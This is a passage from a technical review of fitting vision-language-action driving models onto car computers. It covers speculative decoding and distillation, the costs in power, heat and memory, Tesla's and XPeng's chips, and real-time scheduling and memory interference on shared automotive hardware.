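Trailblazer-F adds a small network that predicts the results of all ten steps at once. The large model then checks the predictions in parallel in a single pass, using each one as the starting point for the next step. It accepts them in order as long as all eight points lie within a fixed tolerance of its own result. It replaces the first prediction that fails with its own result, then completes the remaining steps as usual.

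The large models accepted about seven of the ten steps. On NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, SimWAM's score changed from 86.04 to 86.08 and DriveWAM's from 90.25 to 90.17. The checks are necessary because the small network alone scored only 34 and 45.

Hu and colleagues also measured both models on a Jetson AGX Orin board mounted in a vehicle. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ten runs, in milliseconds.

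| Model | Original | With Trailblazer-F |
|---|---|---|
| SimWAM | 1,710 ± 49 | 870 ± 149 |
| DriveWAM | 5,105 ± 262 | 3,733 ± 778 |

SimWAM's denoising became 2.9 times faster, which is consistent with the drop from ten passes to three or four (one for checking and two or three for the remaining steps). The other 418 ms of the delay did not change, so by Amdahl's law even instant denoising would make the whole system only about four times faster. DriveWAM gained less because it also spends a long time on video calculations.

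The spread in delay between runs tripled for both models, probably because the delay now depends on how many guesses the large model accepts. The average delay fell much more than the delay in the slow cases.

### Development boards and car computers

The Thor and Orin times above come from Jetson boards. Production cars use automotive computers with chips from the same families, and these may run a model faster or slower. A car may have more than one such chip, and its maker may have tuned the software for a single model. But the chip may also have to run camera processing, displays or other networks at the same time, while researchers usually measure one model on an otherwise idle board. A laboratory time can rule out a model but cannot show that it is fast enough in a car. Huang and colleagues therefore insist on measuring the whole delay, from camera frame to finished path, on the vehicle's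 own computer in normal operation.

### Fast planners and distilled models

One of the two main ways to fit these models into a car is to let a large model reason slowly while a small planner runs at a higher rate, using the large model's latest reasoning. Waymo's system divides the work in a similar way.

Jiang and colleagues' figures for π0 on the Thor board show how much can be gained by running the large language model less often than the planner. The language model takes 20 ms per run, and the image encoder and path network together take 32 ms, so running everything in sequence allows 19 plans a second. If the language model runs only five times a second, it occupies the chip for about 100 ms of each second, leaving time for about 28 plans. The gain would be larger for a driving model that writes text, because its slow part takes much longer. The disadvantage is that the planner relies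 on conclusions about an earlier moment. If the reasoning takes 900 ms, its output cannot account for a pedestrian who stepped out half a second ago, and the fast planner has to respond without it.

The other way is distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. *Orion-Lite* (2026) replaces a language model of seven billion weights with a shallow network that learned from the large model's internal results and from recorded paths. The small network did better than the large model in simulated driving tests, so in those tests the large model was useful for training but not necessary at driving time.

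*TuringPAI* (November 2026), by the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model of this kind for XPeng customers' cars. The model has 650 million weights, about a fifteenth as many as Alpamayo 1.5, and was trained partly to imitate a larger XPeng model. It takes four frames from each of seven cameras and plans a path for the next six seconds. XPeng has run it in vehicles at 12 plans a second on one of the two Nvidia Orin-X chips in the car's computer, and has scheduled it for release to its Orin-X cars.

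The model's small size is only part of the reason it fits. At one byte each, the chip could read all 650 million weights in about 3 ms, assuming the Orin board's bandwidth, so the number of tokens matters more. XPeng's engineers reduced that number by summarising the pictures before the language model receives them, which leaves it about a thirteenth as many tokens as the four frames contain. The published timings also include no stage for writing text, so they include no token-by-token passes.

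XPeng then wrote its own software to run the network. With Nvidia's standard software and 32-bit numbers, the GPU took 344 ms for one pass through the image encoder and the language model. With XPeng's software, which mixes 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, it took 70 ms, less than the 83 ms between two plans. The 70 ms excludes image preparation, data transfers, the work of the chip's separate neural accelerators and the final calculation of the path, so the delay from camera to path is longer.

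Summarising the pictures had little effect on performance. All measures of path error stayed within 1.2% of those for the same model with the full set of tokens, and the share of simulated frames with a collision failure rose from 0.258% to 0.263%. Both versions are small, so XPeng's driving tests do not show how much worse a car drives with 650 million weights instead of several billion.

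## What do power, heat, memory prices and a car's lifetime allow?

XPeng shrank its driving model to fit a chip that its customers' cars already have. A larger computer would use more of the battery power that moves the car, produce more heat for the car to remove, and need more memory, which has become expensive. It may also become outdated long before the car reaches the end of its life.

### The cost in range

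An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km needs 4.5 kilowatts to keep moving at an average of 30 km/h. A 300-watt computer raises that to 4.8 kilowatts. The share of the range that the car loses is

P / (P + c·v),

where P is the computer's power, c is the energy the car uses per kilometre and v is the average speed. At 30 km/h the loss is 300 / 4,800, or about 6%. At 100 km/h the car needs 15 kilowatts to move, and the loss is 2%. With a 60 kWh battery, a range of 400 km shrinks to 375 km in town and 392 km on the motorway.

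The computer uses energy by the hour and the motor mostly by the kilometre, so the computer takes a larger share of the car's energy in slow traffic. The real difference between town and motorway is probably larger than this, because air resistance raises a car's consumption per kilometre at high speed.

Powering the computer and sensors for automated driving shortens driving time most in slow, light vehicles. In the shuttles that Yu and colleagues described, this equipment drew 175 watts and the vehicle itself drew 600. The added load cut the running time of the 6 kWh battery from 10 hours to 7.7.

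Cooling the computer reduces the range further. Lin and colleagues assume 77 watts of air conditioning for every 100 watts of computing. On that assumption, the 300-watt computer uses 531 watts in total, which reduces the range by 11% at 30 km/h and 3% at 100 km/h. This is close to a worst case, with a hot day and the computer in the cabin. A computer on the car's coolant loop needs extra power only for a pump and a fan, and in winter its heat can help warm the passengers.

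Carmakers rarely publish how much power a whole driving computer draws. Tesla reported 72 watts for its 2019 computer, which would reduce range by less than 2% at 30 km/h. Each of Waymo's two sensor chips draws up to 75 watts, not counting the CPUs and GPUs beside them.

### A billion cars

A 300-watt computer in a car driven for an hour a day uses 0.3 kWh daily, about enough energy to drive an electric car two kilometres. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023) estimates the emissions such computers would produce worldwide by multiplying the number of automated cars, the power of each computer, the hours each car drives, and the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

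With a billion cars driving one hour a day, a computer of 840 watts would produce about as much greenhouse gas as all data centres did at the time, roughly 0.14 billion tonnes a year. The energy is easy to check:

1 billion × 0.84 kW × 365 hours = 307 billion kWh a year.

Sudhakar and colleagues also varied the assumptions. In more than 90% of their scenarios, each car's computer had to use less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep the computers' total emissions below those of the data centres. In one scenario for 2050, with nearly all cars automated and the computing work doubling every three years, hardware efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to stay under the same limit.

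Sudhakar and colleagues calculated the 840-watt threshold with a model and did not measure it in a car. At 300 watts, the same fleet would emit about 0.05 billion tonnes. Data centres have also grown a great deal since the study, so they are now a much larger benchmark. A car that averages 30 km/h uses five times as much energy to move as to run an 840-watt computer. The result is more useful as a warning about growth, and *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design* (2024) cites it that way to argue that chip designers should consider the effects of their designs at scale.

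### Heat

The Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body, grades chips by the range of surrounding temperatures in which they must keep working. All four grades start at −40 °C.

| Grade | Highest surrounding temperature | Typical location |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 °C | Next to the engine or gearbox |
| 1 | 125 °C | Under the bonnet |
| 2 | 105 °C | Hot parts of the cabin |
| 3 | 85 °C | Elsewhere in the cabin |

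Ordinary consumer chips typically have a limit of 70 °C.

The silicon is always hotter than its surroundings, by an amount that grows with its power:

chip temperature = surrounding temperature + P × R.

The thermal resistance, R, is the number of degrees a chip warms up for each watt. If the silicon can stand 125 °C and the surroundings are at 85 °C, the chip can warm up by 40 degrees. A 2-watt microcontroller can have a thermal resistance of up to 20 degrees per watt, roughly what a chip on a circuit board achieves without a fan. A 100-watt chip can have at most 0.4 degrees per watt, which takes a metal plate and a fast flow of coolant.

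Air that warms by ten degrees must flow at about 25 litres per second to remove 300 watts of heat, while a water-based coolant needs less than ten millilitres per second for the same warming. Fans also draw in dust and wear out, and an electric car already has a coolant loop for its battery and motor, so the most demanding driving computers generally share that loop.

Heat also ages chips. Engineers often assume that the rate of wear is proportional to exp(−E / kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the type of wear. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common value, a chip wears out about 1.8 times as fast at 95 °C as at 85 °C.

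Liquid cooling brings its own faults, and Tesla's 2019 computer may be an example. In the summer of 2026 Tesla gave cars with this computer v14 Lite, a new version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Within weeks, owners reported that the computer was overheating. When the board passes 90 °C, the car reports a fault and switches FSD off until the board has cooled. Several owners measured 96 °C, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026), and some needed a new computer. Stumpf mentions readings of up to 102 °C in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers to Overheat*.

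The new software is a plausible cause, because a network that needs more computation keeps more of the chip busy. But the same fault appeared years before the update, and mechanics usually trace it to low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. Tesla has not confirmed a link. Nobody has counted the affected cars, and other owners report no trouble.

### Tesla's cancelled chip

Tesla's plans for its next car computer involve range, heat and memory. Tesla's current cars use AI4, also called HW4. In April 2026 Elon Musk announced a modest revision of it, with 32 GB of memory per chip instead of 16 and about 10% more computing power and memory bandwidth (Electrek, 2026). Tesla later called the revision AI4.5, but Electrek had also used that name for a computer Tesla began shipping in January.

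*Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* (The Information, 2 December 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned the AI4.5 chip. According to the same report, as relayed in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026), Tesla had switched the design to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones, to save energy, and the chip then could not move data fast enough. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation.

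The explanation is technically plausible. Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. Each wire typically carries 12 to 16 billion bits per second in the graphics memory that AI4 uses, and about 8.5 to 10.7 billion in LPDDR5X, a low-power memory. A chip with low-power memory therefore needs more wires for the same bandwidth, and these take up space along its edge. A modest revision of AI4 would probably have kept most of the old layout, leaving little room for more wires.

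Tesla's next chip, AI5, has several times AI4's computing power and memory bandwidth. But when an owner asked whether to wait for it, Musk replied that it was going to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and added, "Cars will remain at AI4. That's enough to solve superhuman driving." *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that Musk expects cars to move off AI4 eventually, once it is so old that its production line is no longer worth keeping open. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk predicted volume production of AI5 in the second quarter of 2027 (史, 2026, *特斯拉股东会实录*).

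According to Faisal's account of the report, Tesla is considering AI5 and its successor AI6 for cars after all, but both draw enough power to reduce driving range, so engineers are weighing simpler versions. They may also need extra safeguards for use in a vehicle, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026).

Musk's statement that AI4 suffices for superhuman driving is a prediction. In its favour, he told shareholders that the software on AI4 is now about ten times as efficient as in early 2025 and has not reached the hardware's limit. He also said that, as far as Tesla knew, its robotaxis had not been in an accident that injured anyone, but this record cannot be compared with that of human drivers without knowing how far the robotaxis have driven. Musk made a similar promise about the 2019 computer and later withdrew it.

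### Memory prices

AI data centres have bought so much memory that other buyers face shortages and higher prices. Musk wrote on 22 November that AI4 "costs twice as much now" because of memory and storage prices, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that even Nvidia halved the low-power memory on a coming data-centre module because its suppliers did not plan to provide enough for 2027.

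Tesla has cut memory across its range. It reduced AI4.5 from 32 to 24 GB per chip ten days before the reported cancellation. Planned memory for AI5 went from 144 GB to 72 and then up to 96, and for AI6 from 216 GB to 144, according to *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026).

Musk played down the loss for AI4.5, writing that it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints". The arithmetic supports this. *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？* (刘, 2026) gives AI4's bandwidth as 384 GB per second. At that speed, reading 32 GB once takes 83 milliseconds and reading 24 GB takes 63. A model that fills the larger memory and reads all of it for every plan would use most of the usual 100 milliseconds on reading. Extra memory helps only if the model leaves part of it unread for each plan, or if other programs need it.

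High prices therefore explain the smaller memory, while The Information's sources blame the cancellation on bandwidth. Prices may also have contributed to the cancellation, since a small improvement is harder to justify when the parts cost twice as much, but this is a guess.

Memory prices matter more for driverless cars. The memory maker Micron once projected that a Level 4 car would need over 300 GB, ten times what AI4 has, and TrendForce thinks that figure may be too low. Micron's figure covers the whole car, including the displays, not just the driving computer.

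### Cars that outlive their computers

Cars last about 13 years on average, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). *A Management Framework for Vehicular Cloud toward Economic and Environmental Efficiency* (2025) assumes a lifetime of 18.4 years.

Driving networks have grown much faster than that allows for. XPeng's model for customers' cars has 13 times as many weights as the detector in the 2018 system had eight years earlier, a doubling about every 26 months. If the demand for memory bandwidth grew at the same rate, a carmaker that installed four times the bandwidth it needed would use up the reserve in little more than four years. To last 15 years, it would have to install more than 100 times the bandwidth it needed at the start, which no carmaker could afford. Two networks with different jobs are weak evidence for a trend, though, and better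 software can extend a chip's useful life, as the tenfold gain that Musk claims for AI4 would show.

An old chip runs its old network as well as it did on the first day, but that doesn't help an owner who has paid for something the chip cannot do. Musk had assured buyers that every Tesla made since 2019 had the hardware to drive itself. He admitted in 2025 that this was wrong, and explained in April 2026 that the 2019 computer has an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. 刘 gives the 2019 computer's bandwidth as 48 GB per second. The chip's designers claimed a peak of 68 GB per second, which would make the ratio nearer a sixth, but either way the gap is too large for software to close easily. The 2019 computer also has only 8 GB of memory, so a model with ten billion one-byte weights would not fit.

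About 3.5 million cars, 40% of all Teslas on the road, have the HW3 computer. Their driving software had gone more than a year without a major update before v14 Lite, which Tesla made by distilling the network that runs on AI4. The update added functions such as parking, but the software is still a Level 2 system (Electrek, *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*, 2026).

Tesla has offered owners a discount on a new car or, at some point, a retrofit. A retrofit means replacing the computer, cameras and wiring, because the newer computer does not simply plug into the old car. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, quoted by Axios, put the cost at $3,000 to $5,000 per vehicle. Retrofitting all 3.5 million cars would therefore cost $10.5 to $17.5 billion, although many owners would not ask for it. Higher memory prices have probably raised the cost since his estimate.

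Tesla has not set a date or a price for the upgrades. Before its October earnings call, shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Musk did discuss upgrades at the December meeting, but from AI4 to AI5, AI6 or even AI7, and he again gave no plan, price or date. The April statement is therefore still the latest clear one on whether the 2019 cars can drive themselves.

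Phil Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that every privately owned automated car will face this problem. He expects carmakers to offer mid-life upgrades for a while, but they also have an incentive to stop updating old cars and sell new ones. Driverless taxis are an easier case because they may drive for most of the day and so wear out sooner, and the company that owns them can plan their replacement.

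### Using idle CPU cores

In cars already on the road, engineers can also look for computing power that the new models leave unused. Older automated vehicles have strong CPUs because their software consisted of many separate programs. A vision-language-action model replaces several of those programs and runs almost entirely on the GPU. In August 2026, *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Orion, the large model that Orion-Lite imitates, kept the GPU about 88% busy and the CPU about 20% busy over 500 frames.

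Hu and colleagues split the model between the GPU and the CPU. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and each block passes its results to the next. The GPU runs the image encoder and the first blocks, and the CPU runs the rest. While the CPU finishes one frame, the GPU starts on the next. Software moves the split point as the load on the two processors changes. Hu and colleagues chose not to split individual blocks, because the steps in a block depend closely on each other and small differences between the processors could affect the output.

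On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, average latency fell from 521 to 408 milliseconds for Orion and from 443 to 306 for a second model, MindDrive. Orion's estimated peak GPU memory use fell from 45 to 29 GB. In a real vehicle that was also running the Autoware driving system, the original Orion did not fit in the GPU's memory, but the divided version ran.

The latency figures probably describe how often a new plan arrives, since Hu and colleagues optimise the average over a continuous stream of frames. Each plan may still be based on an older frame than before, because CPUs are slower than GPUs at this work.

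The memory saving also depends on the GPU having its own memory, as in the test vehicle. On a system-on-chip such as Tesla's, the CPU and the accelerators share one main memory, so moving blocks to the CPU frees no space and the weights still travel over the same connection. Hu and colleagues say CPUs have become useful for neural networks partly because recent Intel server processors have matrix instructions, which the CPU cores in a 2019 Tesla lack. The method suits research vehicles and robotaxis with server-like computers better than the millions of private cars whose chips are too small.

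In the vehicle's recordings, CPU load rose whenever the map and localisation programs were busy. At those moments, the driving model has to compete with them for the same cores.

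## Can software sharing one chip be guaranteed to finish on time?

Programs that share a chip compete for its memory as well as its cores. Engineers can guarantee a finishing time for a small control program on a simple core, but for a large neural network on a busy chip they can usually say only how often it will finish late. Making late finishes rarer means leaving hardware idle.

### Worst-case execution time

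The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware, whatever its input. Engineers calculate this bound rather than measure it, because tests may miss the slowest case. They trace the paths the program can take, set a maximum number of iterations for every loop, and add up the longest time each instruction on the slowest path can take.

Engineers can calculate a program's maximum running time on a simple core. Suppose a steering program executes at most 3,000 instructions on a real-time core with its own small memory. If each instruction takes at most three cycles and the core runs at a billion cycles per second, the program takes at most 9 microseconds.

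Suppose the same program runs on a large core, where it typically takes one microsecond because its data is in the cache. A read from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. If the engineers cannot prove which data will be in the cache, they have to assume that all 1,000 reads go to main memory, and the bound rises to about 100 microseconds.

A neural network's running time can be easier to bound than an ordinary program's, because the amount of arithmetic is often fixed. The example layer on Tesla's 2019 accelerator takes the same number of cycles whatever the picture shows, as long as its data is already in the accelerator's own memory. The bound becomes much looser when the data must come from memory shared with other programs.

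### Why shared memory makes the bound loose

Programs that use the same memory, cache or interconnect can slow each other down, which is called interference. In main memory, the slowdown depends on how the chips store data. Each chip is divided into banks, which are grids of cells that can work in parallel. To read from a bank, the chip first copies a whole row of cells into a buffer. Further reads from that row are quick, but a read from a different row of the same bank has to wait about 60 nanoseconds while the bank closes one row and opens the other.

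Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, calculated the bandwidth that remains when every request needs a new row in the same bank. Each request delivers 64 bytes, so the rate is

64 bytes / 60 nanoseconds = 1.07 billion bytes per second.

Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin has a measured guaranteed memory bandwidth of 1.04 billion bytes per second, about 0.5% of its peak of 204.8 billion. Guaranteed bandwidth has hardly changed over several generations of memory. Newer memory is faster mainly because it has more banks and faster connections, but guaranteed bandwidth is limited by the time to change rows, which depends on the electrical properties of the cells.

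The Orin has 12 CPU cores. If each of the other 11 has one request waiting ahead of the steering program in the same bank, a read takes 100 + 11 × 60 = 760 nanoseconds, and the bound for the program rises to 760 microseconds. The bound for the slow core with private memory is only 9 microseconds. The real worst case on the Orin is longer still, because a modern core can have several requests waiting at once and a GPU can have thousands.

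Ordinary programs rarely send all their requests to one bank. But Sullivan and colleagues wrote a program that does, and it severely slowed programs on other cores while moving very little data.

Tests are also likely to miss the worst case. Engineers often measure interference with artificial programs that constantly read from main memory, assuming that nothing could be worse. Carletti, Serafini and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a closer look at memory interference effects in commercial-off-the-shelf multicore SoCs*, tested this on two chips and found that some real programs slowed down more than the artificial ones. The worst slowdowns came from programs pushing each other's data out of the shared cache, and no single test program was the worst on both chips. Other researchers have reported slowdowns of more than tenfold from CPU cores alone.

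### CPU and GPU programs on the same memory

*Memory Interference Characterization between CPU cores and integrated GPUs in Mixed-Criticality Platforms* (Cavicchioli, Capodieci and Bertogna, 2017) measured how much CPU cores and a GPU on the same chip slow each other down. The GPU copied and cleared memory while CPU cores read from memory sequentially. On Nvidia's Tegra K1 the GPU tasks took 7 to 35% longer, and on its successor, the X1, up to 52% longer. On an Intel desktop chip, where the CPU and GPU also share a cache, they took over 200% longer.

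The GPU slowed the CPU more. On the K1, a CPU core's reads took up to 426% longer than usual while the GPU was clearing memory. The K1's memory could in theory deliver 14 billion bytes per second. The GPU could use 12 billion of that, while a CPU core could use at most 3.5 billion.

The same imbalance appears on current hardware. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, tested Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Its CPU and GPU share memory with a bandwidth of 273 billion bytes per second, the same as the Jetson AGX Thor's. They ran four typical robot tasks on the CPU, including mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two camera images. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model was generating text on the GPU. On a server whose GPU has separate memory, the text generation did not slow them.

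One run of such a CPU task moves at most 1.6 billion bytes, while a language model with eight billion weights moves about 15 billion bytes for every token. The Spark appears to divide its bandwidth according to how many requests the CPU and GPU each have waiting, which favours the GPU. A car computer with a Thor chip would probably have a similar problem, but the size of the slowdown would depend on its memory controller and the programs it runs.

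Giving the language model less of the GPU hardly helped. Zhang and Ma cut its share from all 48 of the GPU's compute units to eight, the smallest number possible, and the CPU tasks were still much slower than normal. *PairSight* (2026) gives an approximate formula that explains why dividing a GPU's compute units is not enough:

T ≈ T_compute + N × (L + Q),

where N is the number of reads that go to the shared cache and main memory, L is the time each takes without competition, and Q is the extra wait caused by other programs. Dividing the compute units protects the arithmetic time T_compute, but other programs can still increase Q.

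### Why GPU work is hard to interrupt

An operating system can interrupt a CPU program at almost any instruction. It saves the core's registers, typically a few kilobytes at most, and starts a more urgent program within microseconds. A GPU has thousands of threads in progress, so it has much more to save. *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes how modern GPUs switch programs. The GPU halts its compute units, a software routine copies their contents to memory, and the GPU loads the next program's saved state.

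If the compute units hold 12 MB of data, saving it takes at least 44 microseconds at 273 billion bytes per second, and loading a saved program of the same size takes at least another 44. The compute units do no useful work during this time, and the copying leaves less bandwidth for the rest of the chip.

Software often cannot control when this happens. *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications* (Han and She, 2025) reports that frameworks such as ROS 2, which is widely used in research vehicles, schedule only CPU threads. They leave the GPU and neural accelerators to the hardware and drivers, which use simple rules such as taking turns, without information about which network is urgent. Han and She added priorities and interruption for the Orin's CPU, GPU and neural accelerators, and the perception part of an open-source driving system ran 1.61 times as fast as with ROS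 2. Much of the gain came from a better division of work among the processors, and with the division unchanged the speedup was at most 1.29 times. Their system shortens delays but does not provide an upper bound on them.

If GPU work can't be interrupted, an urgent job has to wait for the current piece to end. *UrgenGo* launches waiting work in order of urgency, but this affects only what starts next, so the wait still depends on how long each piece is. In Zhang and Ma's tests, a language model took 69 to 74 milliseconds per token and a vision-language model took 285 milliseconds per image. The robots' CPU tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds, so even pausing the language model after every token would be too late for them.

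Splitting GPU work into shorter pieces makes the network slower. The vision-language model launched about a thousand small GPU programs per token, each lasting 28 microseconds on average, and the CPU could not launch them one by one fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Launching the whole sequence at once, as FlashDrive does, avoids the waiting but prevents the CPU from letting a more urgent program run partway through.

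### Fixed time slots

A timetable avoids most of these problems. Engineers decide in advance which program runs on which cores, and when. If a program overruns its slot, a timer stops it so that it cannot delay the next one.

Each time slot has to be long enough for a slow run, so part of it goes unused during a normal run. Zhang and colleagues simulated a timetable for the neural networks of a Level 4 car, with slots long enough for 80% of each network's runs. About a third of the accelerator's capacity was idle, and 8.1% of the tasks were still late.

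The timetable wastes time because it reserves spare time for each network separately, although different networks rarely run slowly at once. When Zhang and colleagues let a late network use time left over by others in the same chain, idle capacity fell to about 20% and the share of late tasks to 6.0%. This makes the networks less isolated, since one network's overrun can now shorten the time available to the next.

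### Memory budgets

Time slots on one core do not stop programs on other cores from using the memory. *MemGuard* (Yun, Yao and colleagues, 2013) proposed giving each core a memory bandwidth budget. Its software divides that bandwidth into a guaranteed part, which cores can reserve, and a best-effort part.

*Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (Chen, Yun and Mancuso, 2026) describes how the budgets work. A hardware counter on each core tracks that core's memory accesses. When the core has used its budget, the counter triggers an interrupt, and the operating system keeps the core busy with a dummy program that hardly uses the memory. The budget is full again at the start of the next period.

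A memory budget of 100 MB per second with a period of one millisecond allows 100,000 bytes per period, or about 1,560 reads of 64 bytes. A core that reads 10 billion bytes per second would use this up in 10 microseconds and then do no useful work for the remaining 990, but it could still delay a critical program during those 10 microseconds. *ETM2* (2026) notes that MemGuard's period is typically one millisecond, which lets such bursts through.

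Shorter periods limit the bursts but require more interrupts. An earlier comparison found that MemGuard made a test program 1.79 times slower with a period of 32 microseconds. Chen and colleagues traced most of this slowdown to a poor set-up, in which the test program ran on the core that handled the timer for all the other cores. With a newer version of MemGuard, the program was only 1.09 times slower.

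The larger drawback is unused bandwidth. For a firm guarantee, the cores' budgets must total no more than the guaranteed bandwidth, which is 1,042 MB per second on the Orin. Divided equally, that gives each of the 12 cores 87 MB per second, while the board's peak is 204,800 MB per second. MemGuard can recover some of the loss by reallocating unused budgets to other cores and by sharing out spare bandwidth once the guaranteed part is used up.

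Sullivan and colleagues propose a separate budget for each memory bank, because programs that use different banks barely delay each other. This gave the less critical programs 5.74 times the throughput they had under ordinary budgets, with the same protection for the critical ones. The method requires new circuits, so a carmaker could not install it as a software update. Sullivan and colleagues added the circuits to an open-source processor design and tested them in simulation.

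A carmaker could also accept looser control. In *ROSGuard*, Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025) built a bandwidth regulator as an ordinary ROS 2 program for the Orin. It works at millisecond intervals, which they consider sufficient for most applications of this kind, and occupies one CPU core.

*Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) uses budgets for CPU cores to protect GPU work, but these budgets do not limit the GPU itself. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) adds circuits to the chip's interconnect to address a similar problem, accelerators that copy large amounts of data. On an automotive-grade chip, these circuits restored the speed of time-critical programs that the copying had slowed.

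Zhang and Ma limit the GPU's memory traffic with software alone. The Spark has no counters that show what is using its memory, but the number of bytes each layer of a network will read can be calculated from the layer's size. Their scheduler, Ripple, measures how much GPU traffic delays each CPU task and converts the time left before the task's deadline into a limit on the bytes the GPU may read. The GPU may then run only as many layers as the smallest of these limits allows.

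In tests with four mixes of CPU tasks, Ripple was the only method that always kept late CPU results within the 2% target while meeting the vision-language model's deadlines. It uses one of the Spark's ten fast CPU cores and slows less urgent text generation. Because the target allows some late results, Ripple does not provide a worst-case bound either.

### Separate caches and core clusters

Engineers can also divide a shared cache by reserving some of its sections, called ways, for each core. Other cores then cannot push a program's data out, but the program has less cache and may read from main memory more often. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that partitioning helped less on the Orin than on a simpler chip. With some divisions, the test program was slower than with no partitioning.

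On the Orin, separating programs by CPU cluster worked better. A cluster is a group of cores that share a cache, and programs in different clusters barely disturbed each other. *HiDVFS* (2026) tested this on the smaller Orin NX, which has two clusters of four cores. A critical task with 10.1 milliseconds of work ran in one cluster while the other ran a heavy calculation. Over 200 runs, the task's average response time stayed between 10.09 and 10.11 milliseconds, and it never missed its deadline of 15.1 milliseconds. The drawback is that the other program cannot use the critical task's cluster, even when cores there are idle. The competing load ran on the CPU, so the test does not show how a busy GPU would affect the task.

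### Groups of accelerator tiles

Some newer accelerators consist of many small units called tiles, each with its own arithmetic circuits and memory. A network runs faster on more tiles, and networks on separate tiles do not interfere with each other's calculations, although they may share the main memory. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ADS-Tile, a scheduling method for such chips that has to handle the 3.3-fold variation in the networks' run times.

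They estimate how long a network takes with

L = W / (cP) + I,

where W is the amount of arithmetic, c is the number of tiles, P is the arithmetic rate of one tile and I is the delay from main memory, which grows as other networks use more bandwidth. To cover 99% of runs, they insert the 99th percentile of both W and I.

Suppose a network takes 12 milliseconds on average on 16 tiles and 39.6 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, and has a budget of 20 milliseconds. Ignoring the memory delay, the number of tiles it needs is

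16 × 39.6 / 20 = 31.7, or 32 in practice.

On 32 tiles the slow run takes 19.8 milliseconds and the average run takes 6, so in an average run the tiles are idle for 70% of the reserved time. A 2-millisecond memory delay would raise the number of tiles needed to 36, because extra tiles speed up only the arithmetic.

The formula covers 99% of runs if heavy arithmetic and long memory delays occur together, as Zhang and colleagues assume. They call this the worst case, but up to 2% of runs could be late if the two vary in other ways, because a run can exceed the limit whenever either part exceeds its own 99th percentile.

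**Delays from moving tiles.** A scheduler could lend the idle tiles to other networks, but each time it changes the number of tiles, the accelerator has to stop the networks involved, save their partial results, move data between tiles and start again. This takes hundreds of microseconds, 10 to 100 times as long as switching between programs on a CPU. If 30 networks each run 30 times a second, and the scheduler reassigns tiles whenever one starts or finishes, it makes 1,800 changes a second. At 0.2 milliseconds each, these changes would stall the tiles for 36% of the time.

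ADS-Tile avoids most of these changes. Before the car drives, a compiler divides the tiles into groups and assigns several networks to each. Networks may borrow tiles only within their own group, so a change never stalls the whole accelerator. The scheduler gives each network just enough tiles to finish by its intermediate deadline and keeps the rest free for urgent work. A network that runs late can use time left over by others in its chain, provided the whole chain is on time.

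Zhang and colleagues compared ADS-Tile with the timetable and with a method modelled on Planaria, a data-centre scheduler that redistributes all the tiles whenever a network arrives or finishes. They simulated the driving and cockpit-display networks of a Level 4 car, and raised the load by adding copies of the display networks. The table shows how many tiles each method needed to meet the deadline.

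| Display copies | Deadline (ms) | Planaria method | ADS-Tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 225 | 260 |
| 6 | 90 | 440 | 300 |
| 6 | 80 | Not met with over 500 | 400 |
| 9 | 80 | Not met with over 500 | 430 |

With six copies and a 90-millisecond deadline, ADS-Tile needed 32% fewer tiles. Moving tiles wasted 17 to 44% of the processing capacity under the Planaria method and less than 1.2% under ADS-Tile. Under a light load, ADS-Tile needed 35 more tiles, because a network cannot use idle tiles from another group.

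Much of the gain comes from dividing the tiles into groups. With eight groups instead of one, the Planaria method's share of late results under heavy load fell from 23.5% to 7.8%. Adding reserved start times and deadlines to the eight groups raised that share to between 15.5% and 22.8%, depending on how much time the scheduler reserved. Engineers would have to tune the grouping and the reservations together for each car.

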